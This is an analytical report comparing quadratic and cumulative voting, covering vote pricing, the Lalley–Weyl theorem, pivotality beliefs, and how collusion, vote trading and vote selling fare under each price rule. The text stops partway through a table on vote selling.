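# Quadratic voting and cumulative voting compared: collusion, false identities and the case for linear pricing

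## How the two ballots work and what a vote costs

Cumulative voting and quadratic voting both let voters show how strongly they favour an option, as well as which options they favour. Each voter has a budget of credits to spend on votes for candidates, projects or proposals. On a cumulative ballot, each vote costs one credit, so ten votes for an option cost ten credits. On a quadratic ballot, the cost is the square of the number of votes for an option, so ten votes cost a hundred credits. The options with the most votes win under both systems.

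The price of a vote affects how easily people can use the ballot and how much they could gain by trading or selling votes or by voting under more than one name.

### Where the ballots came from

Cumulative voting, the older of the two by more than a century, is used in elections that fill several seats at once. Under ordinary block voting, each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give a candidate only one, so the largest group can take every seat. A cumulative ballot removes the limit of one vote per candidate. With five seats to fill, a voter may give all five votes to one candidate, which is known as plumping. A minority of about a fifth of voters has a good chance of electing someone if they all do this for the same candidate. Illinois elected its House of Representatives this way from 1870 until 1980, and England its school boards from 1870 to 1902. Shareholders in many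 companies still elect directors this way. Some cities also use cumulative voting in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a public budget and the ballot ranks projects.

The economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting in 2012 as a scheme for selling votes, under the name "quadratic vote buying". Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, describe it as a simpler version of a 1980 design by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, who wanted a market-like way to decide how much of a public good to provide. Weyl's scheme dealt with yes-or-no questions instead. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) describes a system in which anyone may buy votes for or against a proposal, at $1 for one vote, $4 for two and $100 for ten. The government then returns the money in equal shares. If a town of a thousand people pays in $10,000, everybody gets $10 back, so a resident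 who spent $9 on three votes gains $1. The paper lists cumulative voting, the older method, among the remedies for majority tyranny that "badly misfire".

In the rule as Posner and Weyl state it, the total price in dollars is the square of the number of votes, so four votes cost $16 and the fourth adds $7 to the bill. People easily misread this rule. In a passage that The Dish's *Buying Votes Directly* (2012) reprinted, the economist Steven Levitt explained the idea by charging $1 for the first vote, $4 for the second, $9 for the third and $16 for the fourth, which makes $30 for four votes. A hundred votes would cost $10,000 under Posner and Weyl's rule and more than $300,000 under Levitt's version.

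The use of money was the obvious difficulty. *Quadratic Election Law* (Posner and Stephanopoulos, 2016) called the scheme "an awkward fit with America's legal and political traditions" and looked for modified versions that could survive a legal challenge. In the resulting version, every voter receives the same number of free credits and divides them among several questions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) attributes this version to Posner and Stephanopoulos, while *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018) traces it to Posner and Weyl. This is the version to compare with a cumulative ballot, because the two can then differ only in the price of a vote.

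### A hundred credits at each price

Suppose a voter has 100 credits. If they spend them all on one option, it gets 100 votes on a cumulative ballot, where the price is linear, and 10 on a quadratic ballot. If they split the credits equally among four options, each gets 25 votes on the cumulative ballot and 5 on the quadratic ballot.

| Options supported equally | Cumulative: votes for each | Cumulative: votes in all | Quadratic: votes for each | Quadratic: votes in all |
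|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

A voter who spreads a budget of B credits evenly over n options gives each option B/n votes under linear pricing and √(B/n) votes under quadratic pricing. Under linear pricing, the voter's total is B votes however they spread the credits. Under quadratic pricing, the total for an even spread is √(nB), which grows as they support more options.

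A voter who splits 100 credits unevenly, with 64 on one option and 36 on another, casts 64 and 36 votes at the linear price, or 8 and 6 at the quadratic price. Georgescu and colleagues define the quadratic budget as a limit on the sum of a voter's squared votes, and they allow votes against an option as well as for it. So four votes for one option, three against a second and one for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. Cumulative ballots normally allow only votes in favour.

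On a cumulative ballot, each additional vote costs one credit. On a quadratic ballot, the first vote for an option costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the tenth 19. A voter who has spent 81 credits on nine votes for one option and has 19 left can buy a tenth, or can buy four votes for another option and keep 3 credits. The rising price is meant to reveal strength of preference, because only a voter who cares a great deal will keep paying it.

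A cumulative vote and a quadratic vote are different units. A voter with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes for one option on a quadratic ballot, and at most 100 on a cumulative ballot. Multiplying every tally in a quadratic vote by ten would not change any result, so comparisons between the ballots have to use shares of the tally.

Suppose two voters have 100 credits each. One spends them all on option A, and the other divides them equally among B, C, D and E. At the linear price, A gets 100 of the 200 votes, or half. At the quadratic price, it gets 10 of 30, or a third. Now suppose one voter spends all their credits against A, while others each divide theirs equally among four options, including A. It takes four of these voters to match the one opponent on a cumulative ballot and two on a quadratic one. If they divide their credits among n options, it takes n and √n voters respectively.

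### One family of price rules

Both prices belong to a family in which v votes for an option cost v to the power p. Cumulative voting is p = 1 and quadratic voting is p = 2, but an organiser could also choose p = 1.5 or p = 3. A voter who splits a budget of B equally among n options gives each of them (B/n)^(1/p) votes, which is 1/n^(1/p) of the votes the whole budget would buy for a single option. For four options, that fraction is 25% when p is 1, 50% when it is 2, 63% when it is 3 and 87% when it is 10. As p grows further, the fraction approaches 100%, and supporting one option takes less and less from the others. The limit is approval voting, in which people tick every option they find acceptable and each tick counts in full.

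Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, studies this family on a stripped-down ballot where voters only tick names and the rule divides their support evenly among the ticks. One of the examples there has 3,210 voters and three candidates. With the ticks held fixed, each of three values of p elects a different candidate:

| Share of the tally | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
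|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (cumulative, even split) | 36.2% | 35.3% | 28.5% |
| p = 2 (quadratic) | 33.5% | 34.6% | 31.8% |
| p very large (approval) | 31.1% | 34.0% | 34.9% |

The third candidate has the most ticks, but mostly from people who also ticked someone else, and a low p heavily penalizes shared ticks. The example isolates the effect of the price by keeping the ballots the same under each rule. In a real election people would probably mark their ballots differently under each rule, so we can't infer from the example how often the choice of p would change the winner.

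Quadratic voting looks like a midpoint in this family, though writers disagree about what lies at the ends. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, places it between approval voting and cumulative voting, while Lalley and Weyl place it between majority rule and dictatorship. The upper end is the same in both accounts, because approval voting on a single yes-or-no question amounts to one vote each. The lower end differs because Lalley and Weyl assume voters have a large stock of credits and decide how much to spend on the current question and how much to save. Near p = 1, the person who cares most outspends everyone else. That cannot happen in the same way when every voter has 100 credits for one ballot and nobody can put more than 100 on anything. The dictatorship result is therefore a serious objection to selling votes at a flat price, but a much weaker one to an ordinary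 cumulative election.

### Where the credits come from

Ford notes that voters may all get the same number of credits, get a number that depends on the stock they hold in a company, or buy credits with money. How voters get their credits matters a good deal for security.

With issued credits, each registered voter gets the same budget for free and cannot exchange it for money. Some designs limit the credits to one ballot, while others let voters save them for later questions.

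In the original quadratic scheme, voters buy their credits with money, and the price rule is the main limit on the influence of wealth. Posner and Weyl point out that if a thousand poor people each spend $1 on a single vote, a rich opponent would need more than $1 million to outvote them. At a flat price of $1 a vote, the same opponent would need only $1,001.

In holdings-based voting, power depends on the shares or tokens in an account. For example, in a company that uses cumulative voting, a shareholder with 100 shares in an election for five directors typically has 500 votes to distribute. Holdings-based voting can also be quadratic, in which case each option receives the square root of what the holder allocates to it.

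This report compares the ballots under two kinds of manipulation, collusion and sybil attacks. In collusion, voters coordinate how they spend their credits, with or without payment. In a sybil attack, one person votes under several identities or accounts.

If each voter is issued a budget of credits, a false identity brings another full budget, which is useful under any pricing rule. If credits are purchased or based on holdings, a second account only lets its owner split the credits they already have. Splitting them yields more votes under quadratic pricing but not under linear pricing. Any comparison of how well the two ballots resist false identities therefore needs to specify where the credits come from.

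### Four meanings of "simple"

Cumulative voting has the reputation of being the simpler ballot. Whether it deserves this depends on whose task one has in mind.

Voters have to do some arithmetic to fill in either ballot. For linear pricing, Ford gives the case of someone with ten votes who likes one candidate twice as much as another and has to round to seven and three. A hundred votes allow 67 and 33, which is closer, but two-digit numbers are harder to add up. The quadratic ballot requires more arithmetic. To cast twice as many votes for one candidate as for the other, the same voter must spend four times as many credits. With 100 credits, that means spending 80 and 20, which buys about 8.9 and 4.5 votes. If the rules allow only whole votes, the voter can cast eight and four and leave 20 credits unused, or cast nine and four and miss the ratio. Ford expects that many voters will not know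 what "quadratic" means.

To simplify voting in an online survey, Casella and Sanchez replaced the square-root rule with a choice among coloured votes: four blue votes worth 1 each, three green worth 1.2 each, two yellow worth 1.5 each, or one red worth 2. These weights roughly follow the square root of the credits behind each vote. However, respondents had to give equal weight to every proposal they voted on.

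A voter who can do the arithmetic may still not know which allocation serves them best. Ford observes that a cumulative vote for a candidate with no chance is wasted, so a careful voter has to guess who is in contention. The same is true of credits on a quadratic ballot, where the voter also has to judge when another vote for a favourite takes too many credits.

On a cumulative ballot, a party or neighbourhood that makes up a fifth of the electorate may well win one of five seats if its members agree on one candidate, but may win none if they split their votes between two. A quadratic ballot gives groups a further reason to coordinate, because votes are cheaper when many people each buy a few.

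Administration includes printing or programming the ballot, checking that nobody has overspent, counting the votes, and keeping the list of voters accurate. Linear pricing can use a paper ballot. Ford sketches one with several ovals beside each name. Voters fill in as many ovals as they like, and their vote is divided equally among the marks. With quadratic pricing on paper, organisers have to check sums of squares by hand or, if voters enter credits, add up square roots such as the 5.77 votes that a third of 100 credits buys.

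Software narrows the gap between the two ballots. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023) added both to an existing platform from Stanford University, and both needed much the same new controls: buttons to add and remove credits, a running balance, and a block on overspending. They then surveyed 27 students, who had tried only the cumulative ballot, about the screen layout. Some 68% preferred the version with separate displays of credits spent and remaining, and none preferred having no display, which suggests that people want help with the sums even under linear pricing. Wellings and colleagues expected the findings to carry over to quadratic voting with some extra explanation, but the balance is harder to interpret on a quadratic ballot. A balance of 19 credits is enough for 19 more votes on a cumulative ballot, while on a quadratic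 ballot it may be enough for one vote or four, depending on how many votes the voter has already given that option.

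## Theory: how one voter spends credits under each price

Most predictions about how people will use either ballot start from the same simple model, in which a voter acts alone, wants the best expected result, and treats the closeness of each contest as given. Real voters may behave differently, but both the case for quadratic pricing and the criticism that cumulative ballots encourage plumping depend on this model.

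For this voter, the worth of a vote depends on the value of winning (how much better off the voter is if a question goes their way) and on pivotality (the chance that one more vote changes the result).

### The best ballot for a voter acting alone

Suppose a town puts three yes-or-no questions on one ballot: whether to build a library, add a bus route and renew a playground. For each question, let u be the value a voter places on winning and q the chance that one more vote from them changes the result. Casting v votes on a question then raises the voter's expected benefit by q × u × v. The voter wants to maximize the total expected benefit across the three questions without spending more credits than they have.

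At the linear price, each credit buys one vote and yields q × u for the option the voter spends it on. If that product is largest for the library, every credit yields the most there, from the first to the last, so the best ballot is a plump, with all credits spent on the library.

At the quadratic price, a voter who already has v votes on a question pays about 2v credits per vote for a little more, so each credit brings in qu/2v. As long as that return is higher on one question than on another, the voter gains by moving credits towards it, and each move narrows the gap. The returns become equal when the votes on every question are proportional to q × u. The budget of B credits then sets the scale:

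v = √B × qu / √(sum of (qu)² over all the questions)

The voter now has 49 credits and values the library at 6, the bus route at 3 and the playground at 2. If the three contests are equally likely to be close, the best quadratic ballot is 6, 3 and 2 votes, which uses 36 + 9 + 4 = 49 credits. The best cumulative ballot puts all 49 votes on the library.

If the bus route is three times as likely to be close as either of the other two, the products become 6, 9 and 2. Their squares add up to 121, whose square root is 11, so the voter multiplies each product by 7/11.

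| | Library | Bus route | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the voter | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Quadratic votes, all equally close | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Linear votes, all equally close | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic votes, bus route three times as likely to be close | 3.8 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear votes, bus route three times as likely to be close | 0 | 49 | 0 |

If the rules allow only whole votes, the best quadratic ballot in the second case is 3, 6 and 2, which uses all 49 credits.

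So nobody can infer a voter's raw values from either ballot. The votes 3.8, 5.7 and 1.3 could come from this voter or from someone who cares most about buses and thinks all three contests are equally close. A quadratic ballot shows the relative size of all three products, while a cumulative ballot shows only which one is largest.

A voter who ignores this advice also loses more under linear pricing, which penalizes people who try to express all their preferences. When the contests are equally close, a voter who plumps on a quadratic ballot gets 7 votes for the library. Multiplying votes by values gives 42, against 49 for the best ballot, a loss of one-seventh. On a cumulative ballot, a voter who divides their credits in proportion to their values gets about 27, 13 and 9 votes. The total value is then about 218, against 294 for plumping, a loss of about a quarter.

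Intermediate prices give intermediate ballots. When v votes cost v to the power p, the best votes are proportional to qu raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For the same voter and equally close contests, the votes divide as follows:

| Price rule | Library | Bus route | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (linear) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| p = 1.5 | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| p = 2 (quadratic) | 55% | 27% | 18% |
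| p = 3 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| p very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All of this assumes that the voter is too small to affect how close a contest is. In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025), the voter is instead a token holder who knows how everyone else has divided their stake. The best quadratic ballot still depends on the value of each proposal and the effect of one more vote. But that effect shrinks as the holder adds votes, so the holder must solve a set of equations, one for each proposal.

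### From point voting to the square root

Economists in the 1970s called linear ballots of this kind "point voting". Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, credit Dennis Mueller's 1970s work with explaining why voters would almost always put all their points on a single issue. Mueller raised the matter in a 1973 article. Charles Laine (1977) returned to it in a short note, and Mueller (1977) followed with a one-page comment, *Strategy in Point Voting*. Lalley and Weyl later assumed that all voters agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result, and they credit Mueller and Laine with this assumption.

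Hylland and Zeckhauser kept the fixed budget of points but changed the price. In their scheme, as Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the government proposes quantities of several public goods, such as hectares of parkland and hours of library opening. Each citizen requests increases or decreases, and the sum of the squares of those changes cannot exceed the citizen's points. Someone with 25 points could ask for four more units of one good and three fewer of another. The government adds up the requests and revises the quantities. A proposal is an equilibrium if everyone's requests cancel out.

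A citizen does best by requesting changes in proportion to how much they value a little more of each good. They don't need to consider whether they will be pivotal, because each request moves the quantity by the amount requested, whatever anyone else does. In this setting, the square-root rule reveals relative values. But on a yes-or-no question, a vote either tips the result or has no effect, so voters have to consider how close the result will be.

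Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme balances gains and losses measured in points. Tideman and Plassmann note that the result would be efficient in money terms only if a point had the same dollar value for everyone, and they find it implausible that a government could know enough to arrange this. They still call equal points "undoubtedly attractive" when all goods are public and come from existing resources, because differences in wealth then do not affect the result.

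### The Lalley–Weyl theorem

In Lalley and Weyl's 2018 model of a single yes-or-no question, voters can save unspent credits for later decisions. If voters have to buy their credits, they save money instead. Either way, a voter stops buying votes when the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Under quadratic pricing, a voter with three times as much at stake as another buys three times as many votes, if both see the same chance of changing the result. Each side's votes are then proportional to its members' total stake, so the side with more at stake wins.

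A price rule is "robustly optimal" if the side with the larger total value wins for any number of voters, any set of values and any level of pivotality that the voters share. *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017) proves that a price rule is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic. Under quadratic pricing, every voter buys votes in the same proportion to their value, so the side with the larger total value buys more votes. Under any other price rule, votes are not always proportional to value, and one can construct an electorate in which the side with the smaller total value wins.

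For example, one person with a value of 3 might vote against four people with a value of 1 each. The four have more at stake together, and at the quadratic price they win by 4 votes to 3. But at p = 1.5, votes are proportional to the square of value, and the one person wins by 9 to 4. If there are only two opponents, the one person has more at stake and wins by 3 to 2 at the quadratic price. But at p = 3, votes are proportional to the square root of value, and the pair wins by 2 to 1.7.

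The theorem assumes that credits are worth something to the voter outside the current question, either because they cost money or because the voter can save them. It also assumes that all voters share one estimate of pivotality, which is plausible only in a large electorate, and that each voter acts alone and has a single identity. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) identifies this last assumption as the weak point on blockchains, where anyone can open more accounts.

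*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that common pivotality is not exactly true even for fully rational voters. In its model, a large group of people buy votes on one question. They know how values are distributed in the population but not anyone else's value, and they respond to one another's expected behaviour. When the distribution is evenly balanced between the two sides, everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to their value. When one side has more at stake on average, almost everyone still does, but an occasional extremist on the weaker side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone.

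Extremists matter because people in a lopsided contest see little chance of a tie and buy very few votes. If they bought too few, many people on the losing side would find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to win. The majority therefore has to buy just enough votes to make this worthwhile only for those with the most extreme values. With N voters, the chance that the electorate contains such a person is on the order of 1/N. The expected loss of welfare therefore shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, so the efficiency claim still holds for large groups. The proof assumes that the result changes smoothly when the totals are nearly equal, rather than jumping at a tie.

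The theorem proves less than the word "unique" may suggest, because Lalley and Weyl are comparing ways of pricing votes. They acknowledge that an older scheme by William Vickrey, in which people pay for the effect of their stated preferences on others, was the first fully optimal one. They prefer quadratic voting partly because even a very small group can manipulate Vickrey's scheme by colluding. "Optimal" here means producing the largest total value, measured in whatever voters spend.

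Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, show that in large electorates each price leads to its own way of weighing intensity against numbers. Suppose a quarter of voters would pay ten times as much to win as each of the other three-quarters. The quarter wins if the exponent p is below about 3.1 and loses if it is higher. Someone who wanted numbers to count for more could reasonably choose p = 4, and the theorem provides no argument against that choice. They also found that only the shape of the price near zero matters, because each person buys very few votes when the electorate is large. Some price curves that are not quadratic therefore give the same results as quadratic pricing in the limit.

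When people buy credits with money, their influence depends on their willingness to pay, which rises with wealth. Eguia and Xefteris compare US households with incomes of $28,000 and $142,000, the 20th and 80th percentiles in 2019. If both households care equally about the result and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, the richer household has about five times the influence of the poorer one at the quadratic price and about 1.7 times at p = 4.

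### What issued credits change

Issuing everyone the same budget removes this advantage. It also removes voters' reason to hold back credits, unless they can save them for later. If credits expire with the ballot, a voter who cares only slightly about the result spends as many as one who cares passionately. On a ballot with a single yes-or-no question, everyone spends their whole budget and casts the same number of votes, so both systems reduce to one person, one vote.

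With several questions, the budget fixes each voter's total influence, and the voter decides only how to divide it. Suppose another resident of the town values the library at 60, the bus route at 30 and the playground at 20. With purchased credits and the same pivotality, this resident would buy ten times as many votes on each question as the voter with values of 6, 3 and 2. With 49 issued credits each, the two cast identical quadratic ballots, so the second resident cannot show that they have more at stake on every question.

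The result can be perverse by the theorem's own standard. Suppose a third resident opposes the library, values winning that question at only 2, and does not care about the other questions. This resident casts 7 quadratic votes against the library and outvotes the supporter who casts 6, although the supporter has thirty times as much at stake. On a cumulative ballot, both would put all their credits on the library question and cancel each other out. This is not a fault to people who think everyone should have the same total say in public decisions, but they cannot then rely on the Lalley–Weyl theorem to show that the result maximizes total value.

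Georgescu and colleagues offer the most direct theoretical study of quadratic voting with fixed budgets. They prove that it meets several standard criteria. For example, an option that most voters prefer is not guaranteed to win, which protects minorities with strong preferences, and an option that wins several separate elections also wins when their votes are added together. They also prove that it fails the "no favourite betrayal" criterion, so a voter may do better by giving another option more votes than they give their favourite. Their other proofs concern collusion and how long a computer takes to check whether a set of ballots is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter could gain by changing only their own ballot. This check remains manageable as the election grows, but an equilibrium is not necessarily efficient.

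Some of these proofs matter less once budgets are fixed. Georgescu and colleagues show that a majority can lose with an example in which two people cast one vote each for an option and a third casts three votes for its rival. With nine credits each, the first two would each have to leave eight unspent, and they have no reason to do so in the model. The proof that a near-copy of an existing option cannot change the winner assumes that votes for the other options do not change. But a voter who has spent all 49 credits on 6, 3 and 2 votes cannot give 6 more to a copy of the library without taking credits from something else.

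Georgescu and colleagues argue, rather than prove, that efficiency in large electorates carries over to fixed budgets. They rely on earlier work by Eguia and others on decisions among several alternatives. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies such decisions when people have limited money and pay one another the square of the support or opposition they express. As the group grows, each person spends less, so Georgescu and colleagues reason that even a small budget will eventually be enough. But people spend less in that setting because they would rather keep their money. In the fixed-budget model, unspent credits are worthless, so voters have no reason to economize and the result does not carry over. Letting voters save credits over many ballots would bring the model closer to the setting the theorem covers.

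### When linear pricing does not lead to plumping

The argument for plumping depends on each additional vote on a question being equally likely to change the outcome. That is reasonable for one voter among a million, but not for a member of a small committee, who can cast enough votes to win a question outright and gains nothing from casting more.

Suppose two committee members disagree about the library, the bus route and the playground. Each has six votes at the linear price, and one of them values the questions at 6, 3 and 2 as before. If this member expects the other to put two votes on each question, plumping for the library wins only that question, worth 6. Putting three votes on the library and three on the bus route wins both, worth 9 in total. The other member may anticipate this, so each has a reason to be unpredictable.

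In 2005, the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a voting system for such settings. A committee makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, and members may save votes from one decision to use on a later one. In the most studied version, each member has an ordinary vote on every decision and a few bonus votes to use on any of them. In a committee of seven with one bonus vote each, a minority of three can cast six votes on the question they care about most. They win if no more than one of the other four uses a bonus vote on it, since the majority then has at most five votes.

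Lalley and Weyl extend their dictatorship objection to storable votes. The objection is weak here too, because every member has the same number of votes, and using more of them on one decision leaves fewer for the rest.

Voters with a large share of the votes also have reason to spread them when they want more than one seat. In a cumulative election for five directors, a shareholder with 40 of a company's 100 shares has 200 of the 500 votes. Putting all 200 on one candidate wins the shareholder only one seat, while putting 100 on each of two candidates secures two. To block one of them, the other shareholders would have to give four candidates at least 100 votes each, and they have only 300 votes.

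In a large election, an ordinary voter who likes two candidates equally loses nothing by splitting credits between them if both are equally likely to need the vote. But if one candidate's value to the voter, multiplied by the chance that the vote is decisive, is higher than the other's, the voter does best to plump, giving that candidate every credit. A party that hopes for two seats may still need its supporters to spread their votes over two candidates, which takes coordination.

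### Unequal beliefs about pivotality

A voter's best ballot depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote, so mistaken beliefs about that chance can distort the result. This is the main argument Goodman and Porter (2020) make against quadratic voting with purchased credits in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* Suppose people who would benefit from a public project put their chance of casting the deciding vote at one in a million, while the taxpayers who would bear the cost put theirs at two in a million. The taxpayers then buy twice as many votes for each dollar at stake, so they can defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost.

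Goodman and Porter then estimate the harm when voters are choosing how much to spend on a public service. If one side casts twice as many votes per dollar at stake as the other, they put the loss at 50 cents per dollar of public spending. They approximate the lost benefits with a triangle, whereas the exact area under their assumed demand curve gives about 39 cents. For a threefold difference, they state a loss of $1 per dollar spent, although their formula gives $2 and the exact area about $1.30. The precise figures are doubtful, but all of these calculations give large losses.

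Individual mistakes need not matter if they average out. The condition for efficiency is that the two sides have the same average estimate, weighted by what their members stand to gain or lose. Goodman and Porter doubt this will hold, because people often get their information from organized groups, which may exaggerate how close a contest is to get their members to vote. Better-organized groups would then get more votes for the same stakes.

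Goodman and Porter add that a fixed cost of voting also favours concentrated interests. In their example, 200 people would each lose $1.01 from a proposal and one person would gain $100. If voting is free and everyone puts their pivotality at 1 in 25, the opponents cast about 4 votes in total and the supporter casts 2. If it costs $1 to take part, that dollar is subtracted from each person's stake, so the opponents' total falls to 0.04 votes, the supporter still casts almost 2, and the proposal passes. Under one-person-one-vote it would fail, because each opponent's stake still exceeds the cost of voting by a cent. If the opponents stood to lose only 99 cents each, they would stay at home and the proposal would pass under that system too.

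Weyl (2015) had already examined unequal beliefs in a draft of *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* and reached much more favourable results. His measure of inefficiency is 0% when every decision goes to the side with more at stake and 100% when every decision goes to the other side. In one set of examples, voters do not know how opinion is distributed and treat their own view as a clue. Supporters of the likely loser then expect a closer contest than supporters of the likely winner do, so they buy more votes relative to their stakes. Inefficiency never exceeds 5% in his examples. In a case based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, it is 4%, compared with 47% for one-person-one-vote. The effect is limited because a side that won too often would no longer be the likely loser. However, one-person-one-vote is fully efficient in some of the symmetrical cases, where quadratic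 voting loses up to 2.2%.

Weyl also considers voters who make random errors in estimating how likely their votes are to change the outcome. When the two sides are evenly balanced, his formula gives an inefficiency of about 5% if the standard deviation of these errors is half the average estimate, and about 15% if it equals the average. One-person-one-vote has an inefficiency of about 10% when values follow a bell curve, and quadratic voting does as badly once the standard deviation reaches about 76% of the average. (The draft says 57%, which is the square of the correct figure.) When one side clearly has more at stake, Weyl expects the inefficiency to fade as the electorate grows.

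These estimates only partly answer Goodman and Porter. Weyl assumes that random errors are unrelated to what voters want, which excludes a well-organized group that misleads its own members. In his examples with uncertain opinion, beliefs can differ between the two sides, but voters reason correctly from what they know. He also says he proves none of the results "fully rigorously". He labels some as claims, in which he has at least 90% confidence, and others as conjectures, in which he has about 75%. The abstract of the published version of *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* also says the analysis relies on conjectures that others have proved only in similar settings.

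Both sides of this dispute assume that voters can buy more votes when they feel more influential. Issued credits weaken the objection because each voter's budget is fixed. If a group persuades its members that every contest is twice as likely to be close as it really is, all the products double and their quadratic ballots stay the same. Exaggeration works only when it makes one question seem closer than the others. If the voter with 49 credits wrongly believes that the bus route is three times as likely to be close, they raise their votes for it from 3 to 5.7, which is less than double.

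On a cumulative ballot, the same mistake leads the voter to move all 49 votes from the library to the bus route. A smaller mistake might have no effect, since the voter switches only when the bus route seems more than twice as likely to be close as the library. Under linear pricing, false rumours about which contests are close therefore most affect voters who are nearly indifferent between two options, and those voters may move their whole budget.

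## Theory: what colluding voters gain under each price

Voters can do better by coordinating than by acting alone under both quadratic and linear pricing. Under quadratic pricing, the first vote on a question takes the fewest credits, so voters can get more votes from their credits by each casting a few on the questions the others care about. Under linear pricing, every vote takes the same number of credits, so coordination helps only through the choice of which options a group puts its votes on.

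### Trading votes

Suppose two residents have 100 credits each. One cares only about the library and the other only about the playground. Under quadratic voting, each casts 10 votes on their own question if they act alone. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both questions, each casts about 7.1 votes per question, for a combined 14.1. Under linear pricing, the same deal gives each question 50 + 50 = 100 votes, the same number one resident would have cast alone.

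Under the quadratic price, the gain grows with the number of traders. If k voters each care about a different question and each divides a budget of B credits equally among all k questions, every question gets k × √(B/k) = √k × √B votes. Four traders therefore double the √B votes each could cast alone on their own question, and nine triple them. Under the linear price, each question gets k × B/k = B votes, however many people join.

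Allowing only whole votes limits the gain, because each vote then costs at least one credit. A hundred traders with 100 credits each reach this limit when they all cast one vote on each of a hundred questions. Each question then gets 100 votes, ten times as many as its supporter could have cast alone, and the ballots look the same as cumulative ballots with votes spread evenly.

A trade can change the results. Suppose two opponents spend 100 and 4 credits against the library, and two others spend the same amounts against the playground. Under quadratic voting, the two supporters lose both questions by 12 votes to 10 without a trade, but win both by 14.1 to 12 with one. At the linear price, they lose both by 104 to 100 whether or not they trade.

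The gain is smaller when the traders' interests overlap. The voter with 49 credits whose best ballot was 6, 3 and 2 votes might trade with someone whose best ballot is 2, 3 and 6. Together they cast 8, 6 and 8. If each casts 4, 3 and 4 instead, the totals stay the same and each spends 41 credits rather than 49. If each then uses the remaining 8 credits to scale up their ballot, every total rises by about 9%. The gain is 41% for two people who care about entirely different questions, and zero for two with identical ballots.

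Yu, Gao and colleagues prove the two-voter result for Optimism in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025). Optimism is a blockchain project in which selected voters reward work that has already proved useful. It used quadratic voting in its first funding round, average votes in the second and versions of the median in the third and fourth. Averaging is a form of linear pricing if the average includes voters who gave a project nothing, and Yu and colleagues find no gain from trading in that case.

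Linear pricing resists manipulation here only if the organisers include voters who gave a project nothing when they calculate its average. If they leave those voters out, opponents can lower the average by giving the project a tiny amount. For a project with ten supporters, five such opponents reduce the average by about a third.

Traders also have a reason to cheat. If the library's supporter accepts the partner's 7.1 votes and then spends all 100 of their own credits on the library, the library gets 17.1 votes and the playground gets only 7.1. A secret ballot makes this hard to detect, so strangers have little reason to trust each other. But people who vote together repeatedly can end a deal when the results look wrong.

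### Saving credits without changing the tally

Georgescu and colleagues study deals between voters that leave every tally unchanged but reduce what those voters pay. They count a deal as beneficial only if nobody in it pays more than before and at least one person pays less. If voters have a fixed budget, they benefit only if they have something else to spend the saved credits on.

One way for colluding voters to save credits is to cancel opposing votes. In one example, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, for a net total of 3. The total is the same if the third voter casts 2 votes, the fifth casts 1 and the others cast none, but the cost under quadratic pricing falls from 157 credits to 5. Linear pricing would also reward cancelling if the ballot allowed votes against an option, since the cost would fall from 23 credits to 3.

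The other method is to swap votes between options. Suppose one voter casts 6 votes for the library and 2 for the playground, and another casts 2 for the library and 6 for the playground. If the first moves one vote to the playground and the second moves one to the library, each option still gets 8 votes, but each voter spends 34 credits instead of 40 under quadratic pricing. Under linear pricing, each spends 8 credits either way.

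Even people who rank the options in the same order can gain from swapping. Georgescu and colleagues give this example, in which the totals for all three options stay the same:

| | Votes before | Quadratic cost | Votes after | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 6, 5, −4 | 77 | 7, 4, −3 | 74 |
| Second voter | 10, 1, −1 | 102 | 9, 2, −2 | 89 |

At the linear price, the first voter would spend 14 credits instead of 15 and the second would spend 13 instead of 12, so the second voter would have no reason to agree.

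Larger groups can swap votes in a circle. One member might give the library more votes than the bus route, another the bus route more than the playground, and a third the playground more than the library. Georgescu and colleagues prove that such a circle is enough for a beneficial deal if the votes on each option are all in favor or all against, and at least one member's vote counts on their two options differ by two or more. They expect almost every real election to contain such a circle, because people's preferences rarely line up perfectly. The members would still have to find one another and keep their promises.

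### Selling part of a budget

The same arithmetic applies to vote buying, with money in place of a returned favour. Suppose each voter has 100 credits and a buyer pays some voters to spend a few credits on the buyer's option. The table shows the share of their possible votes for one favourite option that each seller gives up, and how many sellers it takes to provide as many votes as one full ballot.

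| Credits sold | Quadratic: votes gained by the buyer | Quadratic: seller's loss | Quadratic: sellers needed | Linear: votes gained by the buyer | Linear: seller's loss | Linear: sellers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 10 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 5 | 4 | 4% | 25 |
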